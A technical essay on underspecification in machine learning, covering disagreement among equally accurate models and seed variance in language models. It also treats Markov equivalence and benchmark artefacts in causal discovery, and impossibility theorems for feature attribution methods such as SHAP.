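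D'Amour and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. They trained it from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then used sentences in which grammar and context settle the answer, and measured how much changing the pronoun's gender altered the probability that a model assigned to a profession such as "doctor". The correlation between this effect and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. Some models therefore relied on occupational stereotypes much more than others, although their ordinary accuracy was almost the same.

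D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, so the most accurate model on such photographs has to use the ink as a clue. Every good model will have the same defect, so choosing another seed won't help. In an underspecified pipeline, some good models may already behave as intended, but the developer needs a different test to find them.

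### Different predictions for the same person

Equally accurate models can also disagree on the original data. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 people, 25 for each combination of two yes-or-no features. Four linear classifiers reach 75% accuracy, the highest any linear classifier can achieve on this data.

| Features | Correct answer | A | B | C | D |
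|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 0, 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1, 0 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | no | yes | no | no | no |

Any two of these classifiers disagree about 50 of the 100 people, and all 100 people's classifications depend on which classifier the developer picks. If the population has the same proportions, no classifier will stay ahead as the validation set grows.

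Marx and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity and measure it in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a developer replaced the best model with one other model whose error is within a set tolerance. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one such model. To compute ambiguity for linear classifiers, they find the most accurate classifier that reverses each person's prediction and check whether its error is within the tolerance.

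They applied both measures to data that the news organization ProPublica had compiled about defendants scored by COMPAS. The best linear classifier for predicting rearrest was wrong for 32.7% of the training cases. With a tolerance of one percentage point, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%. Across eight datasets about reoffending or failure to appear in court, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the data on violent crime, it affected 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants.

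Different models may account for different reversals in an ambiguity of 44%, so two good models may typically disagree about fewer than 44% of people. The discrepancy is more useful to a developer about to replace one model with another, though it is also a worst case. Ambiguity and discrepancy can both be larger when error rates are high, because two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Two classifiers with error rates of 5%, for example, disagree on at most 10% of cases.

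The competing models are also not clearly worse than the best model. The one whose predictions differed most from the best model's had a test error of 34.5%, against 33.4% for the best model. The two models disagreed on 15% of about 1,080 test cases, so the 1.1-point gap is smaller than its standard error of 1.2 points. A larger test set might show that one model is better, but this one could not.

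Ordinary retraining can miss most of the conflict between equally good models. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties to the COMPAS data, they found a discrepancy of 7% and an ambiguity of 10%, far below the exact figures. The differences D'Amour and colleagues found by changing seeds are likewise lower limits on how much such models can differ. Comparing only yes-or-no predictions can hide further differences. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two classifiers make identical yes-or-no predictions but assign one person risks of 9.3% and 40.0%.

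### Language models trained with different seeds

Few researchers can afford to train a large language model many times, so most of the evidence comes from small ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The runs cover five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds for each size. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training data.

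Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds for each model size to measure how much the models' probabilities for the next word or word fragment differ. The models first became more alike, as they all learned how common each word is, and then diverged as they began to use context. Later in training, the larger models slowly converged again. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun, although their predictions improved throughout. Differences remained greatest for rare words and for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

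Some of the variation between seeds comes from training runs that went wrong. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model had sudden loss spikes during training and ended up unusually far from the others. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3 in their sample, so they may have understated how similar successful runs of that size become.

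Larger models are also more consistent in whether they acquire a skill. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested ten Pythia seeds per size on a prompt that requires the model to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The training step at which they learned it still varied with the seed.

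Scale helps less when the training data support two different rules. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to turn English statements into questions. Turning "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" fits both a rule that moves the main verb's auxiliary and a rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move", only the main-verb rule gives a grammatical question. Every question in the training data fit both rules, though other sentences in the data could make a model more likely to learn one of them.

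With 80 seeds, models with three layers mostly scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently followed the wrong rule. The extra layers made each model more systematic but did not make all of them learn the same rule. A validation set of ambiguous questions could not have distinguished the models that learned the right rule from those that learned the wrong one, but a few unambiguous sentences can.

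Zhao and colleagues also worked with Qwen2.5, a family of much larger pretrained models. To avoid training from scratch, they randomly reset the final attention layer and the output layer, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 versions of the 500-million-parameter model fell into two clusters. One scored near 0% on a multiple-choice test because it didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. But their training losses formed a single smooth distribution. All versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher, so here too the larger model was more consistent.

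Developers more often fine-tune an existing model than train a new one. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) finds that the seed considerably affects both overall scores and individual predictions on two standard collections of language tasks. As an illustration, the paper describes two models that are both 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of cases, the lowest agreement possible for yes-or-no questions at that accuracy. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which fine-tunes models with three seeds each to study cognitive biases, notes that comparisons across seeds remain rare for large models because of their cost. The experiments with Pythia and Qwen therefore leave open how much the most capable current models would vary. They suggest that scale reduces differences caused by a failure to learn, but give less reason to expect it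 to remove differences that the training data leave undecided.

### Combining the models

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the predictions of all the candidates, which they say avoids the impossible problem of choosing one. Unlike averaging explanations, this changes the decisions people receive. In the example with 100 people, a majority vote among the four classifiers is right every time, because only one of them is wrong about each person. The vote reverses a quarter of each classifier's answers. It also isn't a linear classifier, so the developer has in effect selected a model from outside the original class.

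A vote can also make predictions worse. Suppose three models are each right on six of ten cases. All three are right on the same four cases, and on each of the other six only one is right. A majority vote is then right on only four cases. A developer therefore has to validate the combined model like any other candidate.

Combining models reduces the influence of the seed but doesn't eliminate it. If 60% of training runs would approve a particular loan applicant, two single models give the applicant different answers 48% of the time. Two majority votes, each among 25 independently trained models, still differ 26% of the time. A majority vote also tends to select the answer that the training procedure produces most often, which may be wrong. When fewer than 10% of the relevant sentences in Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment favoured the correct rule, average accuracy on the separating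 test was close to zero, so a vote among those models would have confirmed the wrong rule.

Disagreement among the models is useful information. D'Amour and colleagues note that averaging over many retrained models can help detect unfamiliar inputs and lower the confidence of predictions about them. Combining the models' predictions into a single yes-or-no answer discards this information. Marx and colleagues would rather developers report ambiguity and discrepancy alongside test error, so that the people affected can contest the choice of model. They suggest that a developer might give the favourable decision to anyone on whom the models disagree, or deploy no model at all.

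## Why can observational data leave causal arrows undecided?

Suppose that X and Y are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.8. X may influence Y through the equation Y = 0.8X + noise, where the noise is independent of X and has variance 0.36. Y then has variance 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, and its covariance with X is 0.8. Y may instead influence X through X = 0.8Y + noise, where the noise is independent of Y and has variance 0.36, which gives the same variances and covariance. Because the means, variances and covariance fully determine a joint normal distribution, the two hypotheses are observationally equivalent. A validation set can't distinguish them, since each variable predicts the other with the same error.

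The hypotheses imply different results for interventions. If an experimenter sets X to 1, the average of Y becomes 0.8 under the first hypothesis and stays at 0 under the second. A hidden common cause H could also produce the correlation. If H has variance 1, and X and Y each equal √0.8 × H plus their own noise of variance 0.2, the observed distribution is again the same, but changing either variable has no effect on the other.

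### Markov equivalence

A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graphs here have no cycles and, unless stated otherwise, no hidden common causes. Such a graph implies that certain pairs of variables are conditionally independent, meaning that once some other variables are known, learning one of the pair gives no further information about the other.

If X is linked to Y and Y to Z, but X and Z have no direct link, there are four ways to draw the arrows. The table uses a coefficient of 0.8 for each arrow.

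| Graph | X and Z | X and Z, given Y | Effect of X on Z | Variables that respond when someone sets Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X→Y→Z | dependent | independent | 0.64 | Z |
| X←Y←Z | dependent | independent | 0 | X |
| X←Y→Z | dependent | independent | 0 | X and Z |
| X→Y←Z | independent | dependent | 0 | none |

The first three graphs imply the same conditional independence, so they belong to one Markov equivalence class. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, show why no data distribution can separate them. The first graph builds the joint distribution from the probabilities of X, of Y given X, and of Z given Y. The third graph replaces the first two with the probabilities of Y and of X given Y, which can be calculated from them by Bayes' rule. In the fourth graph, Y is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Its two causes are independent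 until Y is known, so data can distinguish this graph from the others.

Verma and Pearl's general criterion is that two graphs are equivalent if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders among triples whose outer variables have no direct link. A graph of three variables that are all linked to one another has no such triple. Its three links can be directed in eight ways, two of which form a cycle. The other six, one for each ordering of the variables, are all equivalent.

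A completed partially directed acyclic graph, or CPDAG, represents a whole class. It has an arrow where a link has the same direction in every member and an undirected line where the direction varies. To construct one, an analyst uses independence tests to find the links, then directs those that form colliders, and finally directs any remaining link for which one direction would create a new collider or a cycle. For the first three graphs in the table, the result is X–Y–Z with no arrows. But if A and B, which have no direct link, both point into C, and D is linked only to C, the last link must be C→D, because D→C would create another collider. All three arrows are then identified without any intervention.

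This procedure assumes causal faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) gives a system that can violate this assumption. A causes B, and both cause C, with B = A + noise and C = 2A − B + noise, where A and both noise terms have variance 1. The two sources of association between B and C cancel exactly, so their covariance is zero. If all the variables are normal, B and C are independent, and the procedure returns B→A←C. This graph reverses two of the true arrows and omits the third. Exact cancellation is improbable when coefficients vary freely, but near-cancellation looks the same in a finite sample. Kugler and colleagues cite earlier work showing that near-cancellation can be surprisingly common, especially in large, dense graphs.

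### Is edge orientation an instance of the Symmetric Bayes Dichotomy?

Caraker and colleagues present causal orientation as the third application of their general theorem. For a class of k ≥ 2 graphs, they claim that no orientation rule can be faithful, stable and complete at once. By their theorem, a rule that directs every edge from a single dataset errs with probability (k − 1)/k, while a rule that reports the CPDAG never errs. They correctly give k = 6 for the triangle, but they give k = 2 for the chain X–Y–Z, whose class has three members.

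The argument still fails with the corrected number. The only symmetries of X–Y–Z are the identity and the swap of X and Z. The swap exchanges X→Y→Z and X←Y←Z but leaves the fork X←Y→Z unchanged, so the class has two orbits, of sizes two and one. Symmetry requires the two chains to have the same probability p, which leaves 1 − 2p for the fork, but it doesn't restrict p further. A rule that always returns the fork is equivariant and needs neither a tie nor a random choice. With p = 0.1, it errs 20% of the time, compared with the 50% implied by their count and the 67% that three equally likely graphs would give.

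The gap between equivalence and symmetry widens in longer chains. Kugler and colleagues note that a chain of 50 variables without colliders has 50 equivalent graphs, one for each variable that could be the first cause. The chain still has only two symmetries, so the 50 graphs form 25 orbits.

The 1/k bound doesn't depend on symmetry, so it still applies even if X–Y and Y–Z have different correlations and swapping X and Z therefore changes the distribution. No rule can guarantee the right graph more than a third of the time for the three-variable chain, a sixth for the triangle or a fiftieth for the long chain.

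Another flaw in the proof is Caraker and colleagues' argument that sampling noise makes different datasets favour different members of the class. Equivalent graphs can normally reproduce exactly the same set of distributions, so their best-fitting versions have the same likelihood on every dataset, and no dataset favours X→Y over Y→X. This differs from a feature ranking, which flips because each sample misleadingly favours one order.

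The seriousness of a wrong choice also depends on how one counts errors. Choosing the fork X←Y→Z gets at most one arrow wrong, whichever member of its class is true, while choosing X→Y→Z can get two wrong. For the chain of 50 variables, two random members of the class differ in about 17 of the 49 arrows on average. If all members were equally probable, a rule that puts the first cause in the middle of the chain would get 12.5 arrows wrong on average, although it would rarely find the exact graph.

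Reporting the CPDAG is a sound response to the ambiguity, as Caraker and colleagues argue, but an estimated CPDAG isn't perfectly stable. When variables are independent, a test at the 5% level still finds a dependence in 5% of samples, which can add a link or hide a collider. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) describes work showing that the output of the PC algorithm, a standard method based on such tests, can also depend on the order in which the variables are listed.

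### Interventions and changing environments

An intervention distinguishes equivalent graphs because it replaces the mechanism that normally determines a variable. In the two-variable example, suppose an experimenter runs 20 trials with X set to 1, then concludes that X causes Y if the average of Y exceeds 0.5 and that Y causes X otherwise. This rule gives the wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, whichever arrow is true.

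How much an intervention reveals depends on which variable is set. In the chain, setting Y distinguishes all three graphs, because Z changes in the first, X in the second and both in the third. Setting X shows only whether X→Y→Z is the true graph, because Y and Z don't change in the other two. In the triangle, if the effects don't cancel, setting Y shows which variables come before it and which come after. This settles the whole order only if Y is in the middle. Otherwise, the link between X and Z remains undirected until someone intervenes on one of them.

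Data from several environments can sometimes replace a deliberate experiment. Suppose X causes Y, and X has variance 1 in one hospital and 4 in another, while its effect on Y is the same in both. The slope from regressing Y on X is 0.8 in both hospitals, but the slope from regressing X on Y is 0.8 in the first and about 1.10 in the second. An analyst who assumes that only one mechanism differs between the hospitals can therefore infer X→Y, because if Y caused X, both the distribution of Y and its effect on X would have had to change. The inference fails if the hospitals differ in more than one way, for instance if they also measure Y differently.

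### Non-Gaussian noise

A distribution contains more information than its conditional independences. In 2006, Shimizu and colleagues introduced LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, in which the shape of the noise identifies the direction of every arrow. Koopmans and Reiersøl used non-normality in a similar way in their example of a straight line with errors in both variables.

Suppose Y = 0.8X + N, with the same variances as before, but X and N are uniformly distributed. Regressing Y on X leaves the residual N, which has the same spread at every value of X. Regressing X on Y leaves 0.36X − 0.8N. This residual is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it, because both contain X and N. When Y is 0, the residual can be anywhere from about −1.3 to 1.3. When Y is at its maximum of about 2.42, the residual can only be −0.21.

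By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that contributes to both is normal. With non-normal noise, the residual is therefore independent of the predictor only when the regression runs in the true causal direction. *DirectLiNGAM* (2011) extends the comparison to many variables. It finds a variable that is independent of the residuals left when the others are regressed on it, puts that variable first in the causal order, removes its influence from the rest and repeats the search.

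Unlike the CPDAG, this method can direct every arrow, but it needs stronger assumptions: linear effects, independent and non-normal noise terms, and no hidden common causes. Noise that is only slightly non-normal carries little information about direction. In simulations with 50 variables and 1,000 observations, Kugler and colleagues found that DirectLiNGAM failed as the noise approached a normal distribution. Nonlinear effects can also reveal direction, even with normal noise, because the cause usually can't be written as a function of the effect plus independent noise.

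### Background knowledge and language models

An analyst may know something about direction that isn't in the dataset, most often because one variable was measured before another. In the chain, one such fact can determine the whole graph. If X causes Y, then Y must cause Z, because Z→Y would create a collider that the data exclude. But knowing that Y causes X leaves the direction between Y and Z open. Kugler and colleagues argue that the usual task, which gives an algorithm no information about time, is artificial for many experiments.

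Some researchers now use language models as a source of such knowledge. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026), for example, proposes a probabilistic way to combine evidence about whether an edge exists and which way it points. However, *LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (2025) argues that language models should have only a supporting role in causal discovery and should not make any decisions.

The 1/k bound doesn't rule out this use, because a language model may have learned about the variables from medical papers or textbooks, which are additional evidence. But we can't check the answer against the dataset. Suppose a language model is right about 80% of such pairs and outputs that X causes Y in the two-variable example. If the two directions were equally probable beforehand, the probability that X causes Y is now 80%, and it stays at 80% after a million observations. One mistake can also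 cause another. If the true graph is X←Y←Z and the model outputs that X causes Y, the rule against new colliders makes the second arrow wrong too. Asking several language models protects against mistakes less than it seems to if they all learned the same false claim from the same texts.

### Algorithms that exploited the scale of the variables

The scale of the variables can also indicate direction. If all noise terms have the same variance, a variable with causes has a larger variance than one without, so the variable with the smallest variance comes first in the causal order. We can then remove its influence and repeat the comparison to order the rest, even with normal noise. But expressing a variable in different units changes its variance without changing what causes it. Ni therefore warns that standardizing the data first, which gives every variable a variance of 1, can harm the results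 of such methods.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that the scale of variables had been unintentionally influencing results. Few real datasets come with a known causal graph, so researchers mostly test algorithms on simulated data. In common simulations, each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. Reisach and colleagues measured this with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A value of 0.5 corresponds to chance, and the average in their simulations was above 0.94.

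They then built a deliberately crude algorithm that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on its predecessors. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent algorithms that find graphs by continuous optimization. When the researchers standardized the data, NOTEARS performed much worse, and neither it nor GOLEM recovered the true graph or even its equivalence class. On a real dataset about protein signalling, varsortability was only 0.57, and the pattern from the simulations did not appear consistently.

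High scores on normal data don't contradict the 1/k bound, because the simulations didn't treat equivalent graphs equally. Reisach and colleagues drew the absolute values of coefficients and the noise standard deviations from between 0.5 and 2. If A→B has a coefficient of 1.5 and both noise variances are 1, the reverse graph fits equally well with a coefficient of about 0.46. The simulation could not have produced that graph, because the coefficient is below the 0.5 minimum. An algorithm can therefore succeed by exploiting the benchmark's choice of parameters.

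Standardized data can still contain clues to the causal order. In a chain where all coefficients and noise variances are 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3, and the correlations between neighbours rise from 0.71 to 0.82 along the arrows. A rule that points the arrows in the direction of rising correlations does better than chance on standardized data from such simulations. In *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) found that the share of a variable's variance that the other variables can explain also tends to increase along the causal order. Sorting by this share, which doesn't depend on the units, matched or outperformed established algorithms on common benchmarks.

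The problem persists in newer benchmarks. *Composable Causality* (2026) measured an average varsortability of 0.93 in its simulated time series. An algorithm that sorts variables by variance reached an F1 score of 0.93, against 0.99 for DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for time series. The F1 score combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and a perfect score is 1. The benchmark now includes standardized versions of its data and a sorting baseline. Sortability varies across real datasets. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) cites two physical time-series datasets at opposite extremes, one on river flow and one from a controlled laboratory device.

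Kugler and colleagues question whether researchers should always treat such patterns as flaws. If variance does increase along causal paths in some field, an analyst can reasonably use that fact. They also argue that removing one pattern tends to introduce another. For example, a method that standardizes variables during simulation restricts the coefficients to a region where near-cancellation is more likely.

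A comparison of FLOP and DirectLiNGAM shows that a benchmark's choice of graphs can change which algorithm does better. FLOP finds only the equivalence class, so in this test it picked a member of that class at random. On random graphs with 50 variables and an average of four parents per variable, FLOP recovered the arrows better than DirectLiNGAM, even though DirectLiNGAM's assumptions held. The classes were so small that picking at random caused few errors. On chains, where each class had 50 members, DirectLiNGAM did better.

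### From attributions to causal claims

Suppose an analyst uses unlimited data from the chain with coefficients of 0.8 to train a linear model that predicts Z from X and Y. The model gives Y a coefficient of 0.8 and X a coefficient of 0, whichever of the three equivalent graphs is true. If X→Y→Z is true, raising X by one unit raises Z by 0.64, even though X has a coefficient of 0 in the model. If X←Y←Z is true, changing Y has no effect on Z, even though the model's predictions depend only on Y. Readers who treat a correct explanation of the model as a claim about causes can therefore miss a variable that affects Z or credit one that doesn't.

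Giving an explanation method a causal name doesn't settle the direction of causal arrows. SHAP software offers an "interventional" mode, but it intervenes on the model's inputs, not on the quantities those inputs measure. Caraker and colleagues compared this mode with ordinary SHAP on simulated data with two correlated features. When the features had equal effects, the flip rate was near 50% with both methods. They caution that the software only approximates a causal version of SHAP.

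A causal claim may still be justified if it holds in every remaining graph. In all three graphs of the chain, for example, X has no effect on Z except through Y. The effect of Y on Z is either 0.8 or 0, and the effect of X on Z is either 0.64 or 0, so an analyst without further knowledge should report both values for each effect. Knowing that Z was measured after Y rules out X←Y←Z. The effect of Y on Z is then identified as 0.8, its value in both remaining graphs. The direction of the arrow between X and Y is still undecided, and so is the effect of X on Z.

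## Does the problem disappear when only one fixed model is explained?

Caraker and colleagues study instability across retrained models, which cannot arise when an auditor examines one finished model. If that model has only one input feature, collinearity cannot arise either. Even then, an attribution can fail to determine how the model behaves.

Suppose that the feature x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the auditor asks for an explanation at x = 0.5. The model could be either of these functions:

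- f1(x) = x
- f2(x) = 3x for x between −1/4 and 1/4, 1 − x above that range and −1 − x below it

Both functions equal 0.5 at x = 0.5, and both average 0. SHAP attributions must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so x, the only feature, gets an attribution of 0.5 in both cases. But moving x from 0.5 to 0.6 raises f1 to 0.6 and lowers f2 to 0.4. An auditor who receives only the prediction and the attribution cannot tell the two functions apart.

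The ambiguity arises because a single number has to summarize a whole function. Symmetry isn't the cause, since no swap or relabelling turns f1 into f2. f2 is also an ordinary function, which a neural network with two hidden units computes as −1 − x + 4·max(0, x + 1/4) − 4·max(0, x − 1/4).

### Testing claims about a model

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result. They treat using an explanation as a statistical test between two claims about a model, such as "raising x slightly raises the output" and "raising x slightly does not raise the output". The user sees the attributions and accepts one of the claims, possibly using a random number.

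The test's sensitivity is the probability that it accepts the first claim when that claim is true, and its specificity is the probability that it accepts the second when that one is true. Each is the lowest value over all the models that fit the claim. A user who ignores the attributions and accepts the first claim with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, a test based on the attributions can do no better:

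sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

The theorem covers attribution methods that have the sum-to-output property and are linear. Under linearity, if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the explained input. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include models that behave alike near the explained input but differently on other inputs, a condition that neural networks easily meet. The baseline must depend on some of those other inputs.

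The proof constructs models with any combination of local behaviour and attribution. In the one-feature case, suppose a model equals x between 0.4 and 0.6, where 10% of inputs lie, and averages about 1.61 over all other inputs. Its overall average is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.61 ≈ 1.5, so the attribution at x = 0.5 is about 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, even though the model rises there. A different average elsewhere would change the attribution without changing the model near 0.5. With several features, the proof can add together one such function for each feature.

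Therefore, for any attribution a, one model satisfies the first claim and another satisfies the second. Suppose a test accepts the first claim with probability h when given a. Its sensitivity is then at most h and its specificity at most 1 − h, which gives the bound. Knowing the prediction doesn't help, because both models can make the same prediction.

The theorem applies to common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where a rejected applicant wants to know which change would reverse the decision. Another is the search for spurious features, where a developer wants to know whether a model responds to something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an image. A feature's attribution, whether large or zero, does not prove whether the model responds to small changes in that feature.

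The theorem shows that having both the sum-to-output property and linearity does not make a method useful for these tasks. The two properties are compatible, since SHAP has both. The theorem doesn't cover methods without these properties. For example, the plain gradient at x = 0.5 is 1 for f1 and −1 for f2, so it distinguishes them.

### Worst cases and typical models

The bound applies to the worst-case models in a class, and a user's model may be more ordinary. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model is rising at x = 0.5 whenever the attribution is positive and falling whenever it is negative. If every model has the form ax, the auditor is always right. If the models have the form ax + b(x² − 1/3), with a and b drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the auditor is right about 70% of the time. In the second case, the attribution is informative on average, although the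 worst-case guarantee is no better than random guessing.

Small ripples make the inference much weaker. If the models have the form ax + c·sin(20πx), where c is typically about 0.1, the auditor is right about the slope at 0.5 only 55% of the time. The auditor's accuracy also depends on the question. It is always right about whether increasing x by 0.1 raises the output, because that increase spans one full cycle of the ripple.

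Restricting the class of functions can remove the ambiguity, but restricting it to quadratics may not be enough. The function 0.8x − 1.2x² + 0.4 also averages 0 and has the value 0.5 at x = 0.5, but its slope there is −0.4. A quadratic with this average and value rises at that point exactly when its x² coefficient is above −6/7. An auditor who knows that the coefficient is above this limit can therefore trust the attribution's sign here, but would have to learn that from something other than the attribution.

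In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) investigate which classes are simple enough. They start with all functions in a class that agree with the model's prediction at one input, then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this second set has a lower Rademacher complexity than the first, where Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels at random points. An explanation that rules out a few functions is therefore still uninformative if the rest can fit random labels as well as the first set could.

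The analysis also covers anchors and counterfactuals, in addition to gradients and SHAP. An anchor consists of a rule that describes a region around the input and the rule's precision, which is the share of that region where the model gives the same answer as it does for the input. A counterfactual is another input for which the model gives a different answer.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
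|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, all polynomials | linear functions, functions with bounded and slowly changing gradients |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth, given enough sample points |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth, given enough sample points |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | trees of any depth, all continuous functions | trees of limited depth, functions with a known limit on their slope |

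The negative result for SHAP is less obvious than the one for gradients, because SHAP also depends on the model's behaviour far from the explained input. When SHAP fills in unknown features independently, its attributions depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. Even with the attributions fixed, a tree of unlimited depth can fit any finite random sample by using tiny regions that contain none of those inputs.

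Perfectly correlated features cause a similar failure in a simpler class of functions. If x1 always equals x2 in the data, SHAP still evaluates the model on artificial inputs where they differ. Günther and colleagues consider functions that average zero and are constant on each cell of a grid. Changing such a function only in cells without data can produce any desired attributions, so the attributions carry no information about the model's behavior on real cases.

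These results use a different standard from Bilodeau and colleagues' test. The gradient at x = 0.5 correctly shows that f1 rises there and f2 falls, but under that test it is uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions. Functions in this class can change direction arbitrarily quickly, so the slope at one point places no useful limit on outputs elsewhere. The gradient is still a complete answer for someone who only wants the slope at that point.

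An explanation can also count as "informative" while providing very little information, because any reduction in complexity is enough. Suppose that a function has a slope of 1 at x = 0.5 and that its slope changes by at most β per unit of x. Its output is then certain to rise if x increases by less than 2/β, which is 0.5 when β is 4 but only 0.02 when β is 100. The gradient counts as informative in both cases. Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much information an explanation provides to future work.

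They also show that an explanation can be informative without a simple model if it includes a guarantee about a region. An anchor with a precision of 1, for example, is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because it fixes the model's answer throughout the region. So is a counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest, since every closer input must get the original answer. But practical algorithms usually search for some nearby counterfactual and can't guarantee that it is the nearest. A developer could supplement a gradient with a limit on how quickly it changes within a stated distance.

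Explanations that are uninformative individually can be informative together, just as two pieces of a code can reveal a message that neither reveals alone. Günther and colleagues claim otherwise when they argue that their negative results extend to any number of explanations. Their claim does hold for gradients of arbitrary differentiable functions, because one can adjust such a function separately around each explained input. Collecting more of these gradients therefore doesn't remove the need to limit the function's complexity.

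Even using a simple linear model resolves only questions about the model itself. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, LIME, gradients and counterfactuals can all assign importance to suppressor variables, such as a sensor that records only interference.

### Querying the model directly

An auditor with access to the model can often get an answer without using an attribution method. For example, the auditor can find out whether raising x from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the output by running the model on both inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and conclude that, once users have defined their task, repeatedly evaluating the model can outperform many more complicated attribution methods.

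Changing the baseline can turn an attribution into such a query. If the baseline is the single input 0.4 instead of the average over all inputs, the attribution at 0.5 is 0.1 for f1 and −0.1 for f2. The attribution now measures how the model's output changes from 0.4 to 0.5, but the auditor could have got the same number by subtracting two predictions.

The number of queries needed depends heavily on the question. Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of the inputs near a given case would lead to approval. As with bootstrap samples for the Rashomon importance distribution, 738 random inputs are enough to estimate this share to within five percentage points with 95% probability, however many features there are.

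Finding out whether any nearby input would lead to approval can be much harder. Suppose each feature can vary by one unit in either direction, and any region of approval contains a box 0.2 units wide in every feature. Testing every combination of ten evenly spaced values per feature is then certain to find the region. That requires 10 queries for one feature, 1,000 for three and 10 billion for ten. Knowledge of the model's structure may reduce these numbers, but without it a small region of approval is easy to miss.

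Direct queries also require access to the model. A rejected applicant who receives a letter with three attributions can't run the lender's model, so it would help them more to be told the effect of a specific change, such as what the model would decide if their income were 10% higher. This is narrower than an answer to "Why was I rejected?", but the lender can check it with one query.

### Sensitivity and contribution

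Attributions can also be ambiguous because "importance" may mean how strongly the output responds to a feature or how much the feature contributes to the output. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that in general no attribution with one number per feature can fully capture both.

Srinivas and Fleuret consider models made of linear pieces, as many neural networks are. Their first requirement, weak dependence, is that within one linear piece the attributions depend only on that piece's coefficients and intercept, not on the position of the input. Their second is that one can recover the model's output from the attributions and the input. They call this completeness, but it is broader than the sum-to-output property because it permits any method of recovery, not just addition.

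The proof uses the fact that a linear function of D features has D coefficients and an intercept, while an attribution has only D numbers. With one feature, a single number would have to determine both w and b in wx + b, and no continuous rule can compress two independent numbers into one without loss. A discontinuous rule could do so by interleaving the digits of w and b, but nobody could read the result as a measure of importance.

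Integrated Gradients satisfies the sum-to-output property but violates weak dependence. In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, a function equals x1 + 3·x2 when neither feature exceeds 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both exceed 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions at (1.5, 1.5) are 2.5 and 3.5, so x2 seems more important. At (2, 2) they are 4 and 4, and at (4, 4) they are 10 and 6. The output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2 at all three points, but the attributions also reflect the first part of the path from the baseline, where x2 has the larger coefficient.

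Srinivas and Fleuret solve this by also giving attributions to the network's bias terms, the constants added at each unit. At x = 0.5, f2's output splits into −0.5 from the input and 1 from the biases. For f1, the input contributes 0.5 and the biases contribute nothing, so the bias attribution distinguishes the two functions.

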